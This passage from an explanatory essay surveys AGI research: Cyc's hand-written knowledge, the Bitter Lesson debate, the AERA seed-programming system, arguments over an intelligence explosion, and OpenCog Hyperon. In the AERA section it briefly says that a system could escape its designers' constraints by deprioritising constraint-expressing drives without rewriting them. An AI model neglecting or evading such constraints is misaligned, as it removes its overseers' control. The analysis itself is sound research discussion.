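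The logic is sound but the rules are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and if each step held independently 99% of the time, the whole argument would hold only 37% of the time. Cyc therefore collects arguments on both sides and applies further rules to choose between them. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but suppose that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc ranks the argument for Basque higher because it is more specific.

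Some statements contradict each other unless their context is specified. There are Jedi in *Star Wars* but not in the real world, and who is king of Sweden depends on the year. Cyc's staff put each assertion in a context, or *microtheory*, with shared assumptions, so an assertion in the context for 2023 does not have to mention the year. Contexts inherit from more general ones. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for example, draws on those for hockey and for Canadian sports. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023. When a new assertion contradicts an old one, a software tool flags it, and the person entering the new assertion can usually fix the problem by assigning the two to different contexts.

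Speed was a harder problem. A general theorem prover can in principle work through any chain of this kind, but with millions of rules to try at each step it is far too slow. Turing had worried about this. The Cyc team responded by writing specialised reasoners, 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations that pass along a chain, such as location. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and beyond. The specialised reasoner stores all the indirect links in advance and looks up the answer. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. The team often wrote a new one after asking human experts how they avoided the slow method.

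Lenat disclosed in the 2023 paper that the team had switched off the general prover about ten years earlier, after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster. This weakens the idea of a machine that needs only facts and a universal method of inference. People wrote much of Cyc's reasoning ability by hand, as they did its knowledge, by anticipating kinds of problems and writing a shortcut for each.

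### Forty years of results

*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history of the project by Yuxi Liu, who counts roughly 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These totals are large for a project of about 50 people. The spending comes to just under $7 an assertion, but assertions vary greatly in value. It would take on the order of a hundred million rules to state separately that mice are not moose, and so on for every pair of 10,000 common kinds of living thing. The team instead loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule: if neither of two groups contains the other, assume that they don't overlap.

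Lenat's forecasts, which Liu traced through four decades of papers and interviews, fared badly:

| Year | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | The team switched to encoding what articles leave unsaid |
| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 to start learning by reading | Staff were still entering assertions by hand, about a million so far |
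| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006 an automatic translator from English into Cyc's language got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | Cyc had about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2015 | The pump was 95% primed | In 2023 staff still checked every new assertion by hand |

Lenat also changed his estimate of how much knowledge Cyc would need, from about 10 million facts in 1991 to 100 million in 2001. His 2015 figure implies about 16 million. These changes make the threshold difficult to test, but by 2021 Cyc had over 25 million assertions, more than two of the three estimates, and it was not learning by reading.

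Outsiders rarely got to test the system. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned it in 1994, and a mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, summarises his report. Cyc could rank the planets by size but had no figures for their sizes. It had the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue. The post's writer concluded that Cyc's answers seemed to depend on whether somebody had entered the particular fact. Three decades of additions followed, so the gaps Pratt found are weak evidence about the later system. In 2002 Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, joined two other teams in a six-month trial that used questions from a first-year college chemistry exam, but each team encoded the chemistry specially, so the trial was a poor test of common sense. In 2015 Marcus himself, writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, complained that nobody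 had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do.

Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among those who sought help from Cyc with forestalling terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the aim at the Cleveland Clinic was to let doctors type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get back candidates for clinical studies, with the reasons for each choice. Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland Clinic work had needed 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions used in answering queries were already in Cyc. If so, that is good evidence that hand-written knowledge carries over to new tasks. But the figure is Lenat's own, and some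 former employees suspected that much of what clients received came from algorithms that programmers had built by hand for each project.

### Refutation, or a different goal?

Critics think Cyc settled the question of whether common sense can be written by hand. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", and Liu points out that its known commercial work resembles what ordinary database and expert-system companies sell. The critics are right that Cyc failed in its original aim, which was to reach a point where it no longer needed people to add its knowledge.

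Cyc was held back by its grasp of English, which Lenat and Marcus described in 2023 as good but "not good enough", and certainly worse than ChatGPT's. The comparison was awkward for Lenat, who had argued for decades that a program must have common sense before it can learn from language. The programs that became best at handling language had learned from text without anyone entering common sense first. Lenat and Marcus replied that such programs merely produce plausible sentences. They reported that ChatGPT said Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, but then couldn't tell whether he dies during it. Individual mistakes by a 2023 chatbot are weak evidence about what learning from text can ever achieve.

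Cyc's defenders judge it by a different standard. Lenat and Marcus want an AI that can be trusted where errors do serious harm and that can trace each answer to its sources. Their best example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine. Statistical analysis had turned up many links between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain a link. In one, a mutation lies next to a gene whose protein, ten steps later, interferes with the breakdown of bone and leads to early osteoporosis. The chain also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patient records. Correlations alone could not have provided this explanation, but Cyc relied on the statistics for candidate links. Lenat and Marcus therefore propose combining Cyc with language models, which is an argument for hybrids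 and no longer for hand specification alone.

In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees "wholeheartedly" that a useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world. But he sees Cyc as a magnificent experiment that showed that encoding this knowledge requires going beyond logic.

More money would not have bought proportionally more knowledge, which weakens another defence of Cyc, that it was small. Forty years of Cyc cost about as much as training two large language models, at Liu's estimate of around $100 million each, and perhaps a project a hundred times larger would have succeeded. But Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total productivity generally *fell*, because the work lost coherence and the chains of reporting grew longer. Every new assertion has to fit with what others have written, and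 only a limited number of people seem able to do that together.

### Content or architecture

A mind's power could come mostly from how much it knows, as Lenat believed, even if typing the knowledge in is a bad way to supply it. The economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's view in a December 2008 blog post, *I Heart CYC*, during a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly machines might overtake people. Hanson agreed with the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko, that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little and that researchers overrate clever architecture. He thought other architectures might well beat Cyc's, but he expected serious projects to import the knowledge Cyc contained.

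Yudkowsky doubted that those contents amounted to knowledge. In his 2007 essay *Artificial Addition*, he imagined engineers who don't understand arithmetic and try to build a calculator by entering sums one at a time. They keep finding missing sums and conclude that addition requires an enormous store of facts, when a short procedure would generate every sum. His worry applies to the daughter example. If the staff replaced the word "loves" with an arbitrary code throughout Cyc, the program would draw the same conclusions, so people supply much of the meaning they see in the rule. A defender of Cyc can answer that the code would still be tied to hundreds of rules about parents, grief and gifts, and that more rules leave fewer other things it could stand for. That answer is reasonable for words defined by their relations to other words, but it helps less with the look of a blue sky.

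Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about why only humans went to the Moon, when human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan. Yudkowsky took the difference as a sign that modest changes in architecture can have enormous effects. Hanson credited culture, which let humans pass on what they had learned and so accumulate content over thousands of generations. Each explanation depends partly on the other, since a brain must be able to absorb a culture before it can benefit from it. This is probably why the example persuaded neither of them.

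Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games. Yudkowsky counted this in favour of architecture. Hanson objected that success at one narrow game reveals little about how many separate abilities a general intelligence needs. But AlphaGo Zero did accumulate content, in the weights it learned from millions of games against itself. Its success is evidence that people don't have to write the content, but much weaker evidence that content is unimportant.

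### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes the general case against writing it. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward. His essay is short, and its argument comes down to three premises and a recommendation:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, over periods slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes the system less able to benefit from more computation.
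3. Two general methods, search and learning, go on improving as computation grows.
4. Researchers should therefore build in methods for discovering knowledge, and leave out what they themselves have discovered.

The lesson is bitter because researchers like to see their own understanding at work in a system and, by the second premise, are rewarded in the short run for building it in.

Sutton supports the argument with four examples. In chess, the methods that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer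 vision researchers wrote procedures to find edges and other features they thought important, but neural networks that learned their own features later did better.

The cases fit the pattern, though not as cleanly as the essay suggests. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, searched enormous numbers of positions, but it also scored them using thousands of chess patterns that its engineers had put in with help from grandmasters. All four cases are also tasks in which success is easy to score and practice material is plentiful, from a simulator or from large collections of labelled recordings and images. When Lenat began in 1984, common sense had no such score, and no one could have trained a network on the world's text. The first premise has limits too, since hardware does not get cheaper at a guaranteed rate. Still, Cyc is a clearer example of the second premise than any of Sutton's own, because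 its progress depended on the labour of a few dozen people, which never became exponentially cheaper.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), which argues that the celebrated successes of learning still depend on human ingenuity, only in a different place. The networks that label photographs are convolutional, which means they apply the same small detector at every position in the image. People designed them that way because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears, so the network does not have to learn this. Designing such architectures has become a specialist job. Brooks adds that these systems need vastly more examples than a child does and that their heavy computation uses a lot of energy. He wants people to judge a solution by everything it requires, including all the human effort that goes into it.

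Marcus had made the architectural point about a year before Sutton's essay, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaGo Zero's builders at DeepMind supplied the rules of Go, a tree search and a convolutional network suited to the board, though the company presented the program as having learned from scratch. Researchers make similar choices about data. Even Liu, who is dismissive of Lenat's complaint that neural networks are a "free lunch", notes that researchers spent twenty years building the datasets behind them. Sutton has doubts about whether language models follow his lesson, because they take so much from human writing.

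Brooks and Marcus show that Sutton's advice cannot mean building in nothing. But in a convolutional network, one design decision about position applies to every object in every photograph, while Cyc's staff had to state that horses have heads, that barns have roofs, and that two horses do not share a leg, then look for the most general version of each statement that was still usually true. Hand-written structure has lasted best where a small amount of it covers many cases, and Jeff Clune expects learning to eventually replace even that.

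## AERA: a system that grows from a small seed program

People who build seed programs want them to start learning at once, without the millions of hand-written facts that Lenat believed a program needs first. A European team centred on Reykjavik University tried this with AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which learned to conduct a short interview by watching two people do it.

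### Two kinds of seed

Researchers use "seed" in two senses. In constructivist AI, a seed is a small program that builds up knowledge through experience, while its basic learning procedures may stay as the designers wrote them. A *seed AI* rewrites its own code to become more capable, including at rewriting itself.

Johnston (2023), in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, traces constructivist AI to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children are born with a very basic mental structure and build all later knowledge on it. Piaget's basic unit of knowledge was the *schema*, a repeatable pattern of action. A child assimilates an experience by fitting it into an existing schema. When the experience doesn't fit, the child accommodates it by changing the schema or making a new one.

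Gary Drescher turned this into a program around 1990. Each of his schemas joins a context, an action and a result. For example, if the hand is at position X and moves backward, it will appear at position Y. The program looked for results that were rare in general but reliable under particular conditions. *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (Corbacho, 2019) credits the program with several of the steps by which an infant learns to treat objects as permanent. Drescher concentrated on the abilities of children under two and only presumed that the same mechanism would work for later stages.

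Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level after rewriting itself many times. The AI Alignment Forum's copy of the entry lists understanding its own source code among the abilities the program would need. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1966 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) treats this passage as the best-known form of the idea.

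### Why the Gödel machine remains a theory

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a precise design for a program that rewrites itself. Its solver works on tasks, and its searcher looks for a change to the program and a proof that the change would help, as measured by a utility function the designers supply. The machine makes the change only after it finds the proof.

To replace a sorting routine with a faster one, for example, the searcher must prove that the change will increase the machine's utility in its environment, and that making it now is better than continuing to search for something else. Running both routines on a thousand lists would not be enough. The searcher must also show that every later rewrite will remain beneficial by the original measure.

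Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this last requirement as extremely hard to meet. They add that nobody has specified a first solver and utility function general enough for difficult environments. Finding candidate changes is also hard. Either the programmer supplies very powerful axioms, which takes tremendous foresight, or the searcher works through possible theorems until one happens to recommend a change, which probably takes too long. Schmidhuber co-authored this assessment of his own approach.

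*The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (Skaba, 2018) describes another self-programming project, an attempt to have a humanoid robot write its own control programs. The search grows quickly, since allowing ten more bits of program multiplies the number of possible strings by 1,024. Skaba points out that nobody knows the right fitness function for general intelligence, and that each candidate core might need about three years of experience before anyone could judge it. He therefore has the robot search only for tiny programs, on top of a core that people wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, replaces proofs with practical tests.

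### What AERA starts with

AERA's designers wanted it to control machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. They adopt the AI researcher Pei Wang's working definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, so they expect the system to perform as well as it can rather than find the optimum. They call their method constructivist but do not model a child, and write that their work is not "biologically inspired" in any "interesting or important sense".

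For the interview experiments, the seed contained:

- *drives*, or top-level goals, such as pleasing the interviewer
- hand-written models that connect drives to observable events, such as the interviewer saying "thank you"
- basic commands to move a hand, grab, release and point
- categories for the input, including object type, colour, speech and each person's role
- models of what the commands do, for example that grabbing an object attaches it to the hand.

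The seed runs on a fixed program, the *executive*, which contains general procedures for matching patterns, making models and scheduling work. AERA also relies on separate devices for tasks such as speech recognition. The seed is small compared with what the system later learns, but people wrote a substantial amount of the code that makes this learning possible.

### How AERA forms and discards models

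A model in AERA is a small piece of code with a left-hand pattern and a right-hand pattern. When something matches the left-hand pattern, the model predicts the right-hand one. A model may also contain simple equations. For example, it can predict where a moving object will be by adding speed multiplied by time to the object's current position. The 2013 version could learn only linear equations and had to approximate anything more complicated.

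AERA makes new models when it is surprised, either because a prediction fails or because it achieves a goal without having predicted success. It goes through a buffer of recent events, removes those that existing models already account for, and builds a candidate model from each of the rest. The rule behind this is that what comes earlier may be the cause of what comes later. Many of these guesses will be wrong, so AERA scores each model by its later predictions:

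reliability = correct predictions ÷ (all predictions + 1)

The extra 1 lowers the reliability of models that have made few predictions. A model that has made one prediction and got it right has a reliability of 0.5, while a model with 90 correct predictions out of 100 has 0.89. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, its predictions no longer affect the rest of the system, but AERA continues to check them in case its reliability recovers. If reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

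A model may be right only under certain conditions. Nivel and colleagues illustrate this with a model according to which every bus goes to Reykjavik University. The system observes four buses:

| Colour | Line | Licence plate | Goes to the university? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 19 | SX445 | yes |
| yellow | 19 | KH203 | yes |
| yellow | 14 | PK238 | no |
| yellow | 15 | UH714 | no |

The two successes differ only in the licence plate, so AERA replaces the plate with a variable, giving the condition "yellow, line 19, any plate". The failures differ in both line and plate, so AERA treats "yellow, any line, any plate" as a reason not to expect success. That condition also covers line 19, so AERA adds an exception for it. It can then stop processing licence plates and learn a simpler model without them.

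### Chaining models and dividing computing time

AERA plans with the same models it uses to predict. In forward chaining, one model's prediction triggers another model. In backward chaining, a goal matches a model's right-hand pattern, and the left-hand pattern becomes a sub-goal. To move a cube, for instance, AERA works back to moving the hand that holds it, and then to grabbing the cube, which is a command it can carry out. If there is time, it simulates the consequences of a sub-goal before acting on it. It drops a plan that would make a more valuable goal fail.

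The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of the models that led to it, so it falls as the chain grows, as in Cyc's long arguments. AERA uses these likelihoods to decide what to compute next, because it can rarely process everything before its deadlines. It calculates:

- urgency = 1 − time left ÷ (longest time left for any input + U), where U is a small constant
- expected value = urgency × likelihood.

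Suppose U is 1 second, one prediction has 2 seconds left and a likelihood of 0.5, and another has 9 seconds left and a likelihood of 0.9. Their urgencies are 0.8 and 0.1, so their expected values are 0.40 and 0.09. The less certain prediction comes first because its deadline is closer. AERA then multiplies each value by the usefulness of the model that would process the prediction. The model behind the most valuable unmet goal is the most useful. AERA gives less weight to goals that are likely to come about anyway. It recalculates these priorities often and cancels jobs whose priority falls to zero.

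AERA has no separate planner or attention module. Better models produce better predictions and goals, which direct computing time to more relevant events. AERA can then learn better models from those events. Nivel and colleagues call this feedback recursive self-improvement.

### What AERA may not rewrite

The executive is fixed, and the designers also prevent the system from rewriting how it manages its motivations, because a system that could do so might escape the constraints they had imposed. The self-improvement is therefore "bounded". This protection is incomplete because an overloaded AERA system may lower the priority of some drives, and a drive can express a constraint as well as a goal. Unless the designers exempt such drives, the system could neglect a constraint without rewriting it. The demonstration system, S1, did not lower the priority of drives in this way.

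AERA makes very small changes and judges them by results, whereas the Gödel machine must first prove that a change is beneficial. A new model in AERA has little influence until it has a record of success. Nivel and colleagues concede that this approach will not work if the environment supplies too little information or is too deceptive. AERA also has to act on some bad models before their predictions fail, which is acceptable in a conversation about cubes but could cause damage in a power grid.

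S1 was much closer to constructivist AI than to Yudkowsky's seed AI, despite the paper's title. It added and removed models but did not redesign the procedure that made them.

### Learning to interview by watching

In both experiments, S1 observed two people who appeared to each other as animated figures at a virtual desk. Motion trackers recorded their head and arm movements, and microphones picked up their speech. S1 then replaced one of them, in either role.

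In the simpler experiment, the desk held three cubes and two spheres, each red or blue. The interviewer asked the interviewee to move them, with instructions such as "take the cube" and "put it there", and pointed to the new location. S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns, and then performed both roles without error. It had learned that "there" goes with pointing, and that "it" refers to the object most relevant to its current goals. S1 had also learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person.

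The harder experiment was an interview about recycling. The objects included a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper, and the vocabulary had 100 words. The designers supplied no grammar or list of permitted sentences. Their seed rewarded the interviewee for speaking and the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak. After observing about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, S1 again performed both roles without error, using the correct word order and gestures and choosing the right answers.

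The best evidence that S1 did more than replay what it had seen comes from a variation with a time limit. S1 had watched the interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview that was running late. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately took too long over the first questions, a situation S1 had never seen. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted.

Nivel and colleagues judged errors by watching videos and also used software that finds events recurring in the same order at similar intervals. One pattern of 49 events appeared regardless of whether S1 or a person played each role, and it covered 77% of the combined recordings. The people's behaviour contained somewhat more complex patterns than S1's. This is good evidence that S1 had learned the rhythm of an interview, but it does not test whether S1 understood recycling, since S1 could learn which words answer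 a question about glass without learning anything else about glass.

S1 observed two of its developers, and in the recycling experiment it then talked to one of them. They did not follow a script, but they knew what the system was supposed to learn. Nivel and colleagues thought its skills would carry over to other people but did not test this. The zero error count also does not rule out a small error rate. The recycling recordings lasted tens of minutes each. At the pace of the training interviews, half an hour contains about 200 turns, and zero errors in 200 turns is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%.

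A second limitation is that the designers had solved much of the problem in advance. S1 received the positions of labelled body parts instead of images, and the speech recogniser passed on only the 100 permitted words. The designers had chosen the categories of input and decided what counted as success. S1 learned a great deal within this small domain, but it did not have to discover what kinds of thing the domain contained.

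The recycling interviews also took 480 times as much observation as the block task, a difference the designers attribute to the number of possible sentences. Two tasks are not enough to establish a trend, and Nivel and colleagues wrote that it was too early to claim that AERA would scale. They also acknowledged that AERA had trouble with hidden causes, because it learned only from unexpected events it could observe. Nor could it devise experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge.

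### Seed programming after 2013

Thórisson later argued, in *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence* (2017), that a highly autonomous system needs very little initial knowledge beyond a seed to start learning. *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (Thórisson, 2020) adds two conditions under which such a system could learn about any phenomenon. The seed must refer to things the system can observe from the start, and each new phenomenon must share at least one observable or inferred feature with what the system has already learned.

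These conditions make the claim of generality more plausible but also narrower. If a seed refers only to colours and hand positions, the system can build on those, but it can't learn about a subject that never affects either. The people who choose what the seed refers to therefore influence what the system can eventually learn, even if they write none of its later knowledge.

Building on this work, Eberding and Thórisson (2023), in *Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty*, examine how AERA can deal with imprecise sensors and motors. Standard robotics methods start from a mathematical model of the machine, whereas AERA is supposed to learn this model. AERA's code is public through the OpenAERA project. Thórisson and Minsky (2022), in *The Future of AI Research*, still call for a single architecture that learns causal relations and manages its own knowledge, so they evidently did not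 consider the problem solved.

Two of AERA's other designers took a more commercial direction. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) define general intelligence as "work on command". They reject both the view that large language models make AGI imminent and the view that general intelligence cannot exist. AERA has also influenced work on hybrids. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), written for the Hyperon project, describes a similar cycle of predicting, measuring the error and rewriting rules. It does not adopt AERA's particular rules and scheduling, which fit poorly with Hyperon's other tools.

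### Can self-improvement keep accelerating?

AERA's designers make no claim about an intelligence explosion, but many hopes and fears about seed AI depend on one. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the claim that self-improving systems will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and raises five objections to the assumed growth:

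- A claim of sustained, extremely fast growth needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- One slow step can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest does not speed up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
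- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits, as they have for the shrinking of transistors.
- More computing power buys less than proportional gains in ability. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computation has brought roughly linear improvement.

Chalmers defended the intelligence explosion by arguing that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Turing, whose design ability, he said, was only a little above average but led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing cannot show that the relation will hold through many rounds of improvement, once the easy discoveries are gone. He also doubts that Turing's advantage in design was small.

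Bostrom's defence is more explicit. He divides the effort going into improvement by *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, to get the rate at which intelligence grows. In one of his examples intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. The following equation reproduces those figures:

dI/dt = k(1 + I) ÷ R

Here I is the system's intelligence, which starts at 1, and R is recalcitrance. Outside researchers contribute a constant effort of 1, the system contributes an effort equal to I, and k is ln 2 ÷ 18 per month. Bostrom's result requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. Changing only that assumption gives very different outcomes:

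| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (R = 1/I) | infinite | – |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | 3 | about 200 |
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | 2.1 | 7 |

Bostrom argued for falling recalcitrance from the history of computing, where capacity doubled every 18 months while, he thought, effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that capacity measures intelligence, since transistor counts grew 33-million-fold in fifty years and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. His reply to Bostrom's historical argument is convincing, and it leaves the top row of the table without support.

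This does not show that growth must be slow. Some defenders of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns in their models, so the dispute is about whether the system's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of further improvement. Large numbers of AI systems doing AI research could make that contribution large. Thorstad's evidence of linear improvement also depends on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad demands that defenders say what they mean by a unit of intelligence, but his evidence of linear improvement needs such a definition too.

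AGI requires only human-level performance, so a seed program can reach it without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's objections therefore do little to weaken the case for the seed route itself, and bear more on how long the growth would take. S1 had already met one of his bottlenecks, since it learned from people talking at normal speed, which a faster processor would not have changed.

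## OpenCog Hyperon: logic, neural networks and evolution in one architecture

AERA used a single procedure for all its learning. Ben Goertzel thinks no single procedure will be enough for general intelligence, and since the late 1990s he has led a series of projects that use several. The latest, OpenCog Hyperon, combines probabilistic logic, an evolutionary search for programs, and neural networks, all of which work on one shared memory. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) say in *OpenCog Hyperon* that the design is broad enough to reach AGI, and they predict that simpler architectures, including those centred on large language models, will fall short.

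Goertzel sees more than one way to build AGI. The notes for *Currents 072*, a Jim Rutt Show interview with him about his essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI", list the paths as working at the level of cognition, the brain or chemistry. Hyperon takes the cognitive path. It borrows the idea of distinct kinds of memory and reasoning from cognitive science, but it does not try to emulate the brain in detail.

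### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel argues that different kinds of knowledge, such as facts, skills and sensory impressions, suit different ways of learning. Each way of learning gets stuck on some problems. In his account, the brain gets around this by translating a problem from one kind of memory into another, where a different learning mechanism can work on it. He calls the way the mechanisms help each other *cognitive synergy* and considers it a key feature of general intelligence.

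Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, defines it mathematically, as an inequality between the costs of different paths to a result. In simplified form, handing a problem over is worthwhile if

cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it elsewhere + cost of translating the answer back < cost of carrying on alone.

Suppose a reasoner needs another 30 minutes to solve a problem that a second component could solve in 5. The problem has to be translated for the second component, and the result translated back. If each translation takes 2 minutes, the handover takes 9 minutes in total, but if each takes 15, it takes 35, which is longer than letting the reasoner finish. The shared memory is meant to keep translation fast, because every component reads and writes the same structure. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel adds that components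 must have access to each other's internal states. Otherwise the second component would receive only the information that the first had failed, and would have to start again.

The inequality defines synergy but doesn't show that Hyperon's components have it. The comparison with the brain is only modest evidence that they do, because the brain's memory systems evolved together, while Hyperon's components come from separate lines of research.

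### A shared memory that holds its own programs

The shared memory, AtomSpace, is a *metagraph*. In an ordinary graph, nodes represent things and each link joins two nodes. A link in AtomSpace can join any number of nodes or other links, which allows statements about statements. For example, "Sophia is a robot" is one link, and "Sam doubts that Sophia is a robot" is a second link that contains the first. Hyperon's developers call both nodes and links Atoms, and an Atom can carry extra data such as a probability.

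Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, also consist of Atoms. Goertzel and colleagues give an example program that stores the facts (Sam is a frog), (Tom is a cat) and (Sophia is a robot). It then searches for the pattern ($x is a robot), where $x is a variable, and specifies (I know $x the robot) as the form of the answer. The interpreter finds the one fact that fits, sets $x to Sophia, and returns (I know Sophia the robot).

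Turing's homework rule worked in much the same way, but in Hyperon the search instruction is itself stored in AtomSpace, so another MeTTa program can find it and change "know" to "doubt". Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, gives this as a reason for creating a new language instead of a Python library. Hyperon could run Python code but could not reason about it as knowledge. MeTTa makes it easy for programs to rewrite programs, but it does not determine which rewrites are improvements.

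### Reasoning with probabilities

Hyperon's main reasoning method is *probabilistic logic networks* (PLN). *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) presents PLN as a logic meant to behave like a theorem prover when the facts are certain and, where practical, to agree with probability theory when they are not. PLN gives each statement a *strength*, which is its estimated probability, and a *confidence*, which reflects how much evidence there is for that estimate.

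Its deduction rule goes from "As are Bs" and "Bs are Cs" to "As are Cs". Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard formula for the strength of the conclusion:

s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × (s_C − s_B × s_BC) ÷ (1 − s_B)

Here s_AB is the share of As that are Bs, and s_B is the share of everything in the current context that is a B. Take a wildlife park with 1,000 animals. It has 200 birds, of which 180 can fly, and 260 of all its animals can fly. Of the animals that nest in trees, 70% are birds. To estimate what share of the tree-nesters can fly, PLN calculates as follows:

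- Birds contribute 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
- Among animals that aren't birds, the share that can fly is (0.26 − 0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.1.
- These animals make up 30% of the tree-nesters, so they contribute 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.
- The total is 0.66.

The formula assumes that nesting in trees and flying are independent among birds, and also among the other animals. This is false in a park with penguins and ostriches, which do neither. If every tree-nesting bird can fly, the first contribution rises to 0.7 and the total to 0.73. Goertzel admits the assumption is crude. His alternative formula, which represents concepts as circles in a space of features, gives 0.63 here, which is further off.

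PLN also needs an estimate of how common each concept is, which depends on the context. "Cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but much less probable in astrophysics. If these background probabilities are very uncertain, the second half of the formula has little effect. For deduction, PLN's strength multiplied by its confidence then equals the corresponding product in NARS, a reasoning system by Pei Wang that doesn't use background probabilities.

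### Evolution, attention and neural networks

The evolutionary component, MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search), evolves small programs. It starts from a simple program and marks the places where that program could change, such as an "and" that could become an "or". It scores combinations of these changes, and the best results become starting points for the next round. MOSES also simplifies programs before it scores them. "A and A" and "not not A" both reduce to A, so MOSES doesn't test the same behaviour three times.

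*Attention allocation* decides which Atoms the other components should work on. Each Atom holds some of an artificial currency. The system gives more to Atoms that help achieve a goal, passes some of it along their links, and charges them rent while they remain in focus. This is an answer to the problem of a reasoner having far too many possible next steps, which troubled both Turing and Lenat.

Neural networks connect to AtomSpace from outside. Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov linked Torch, a standard library for neural networks, to the earlier version of OpenCog. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019) uses such a link to train PLN's rules. The experimenters drew the colours of fruits at random, with fixed probabilities that OpenCog was not given. PLN predicted each colour, and the experimenters used the error to adjust the probability attached to the rule, much as gradient descent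 adjusts a weight. To make this training visible to OpenCog itself, developers would have had to rewrite PLN's formulas in OpenCog's language or work out the gradient of each one by hand.

### One task through the system

An invented task shows how the handovers should work. A warehouse robot has to lift a damp cardboard box without tearing it.

1. A neural network examines the camera image and writes "this is a box" and "this box is damp" into AtomSpace, with a strength for each.
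2. Attention allocation gives currency to Atoms linked to damp boxes, so PLN ignores most of what the robot knows.
3. PLN infers that damp cardboard is weak and that a grip from above will probably tear it. It has no rule about which grip would work, so every other conclusion has low confidence, and PLN is stuck.
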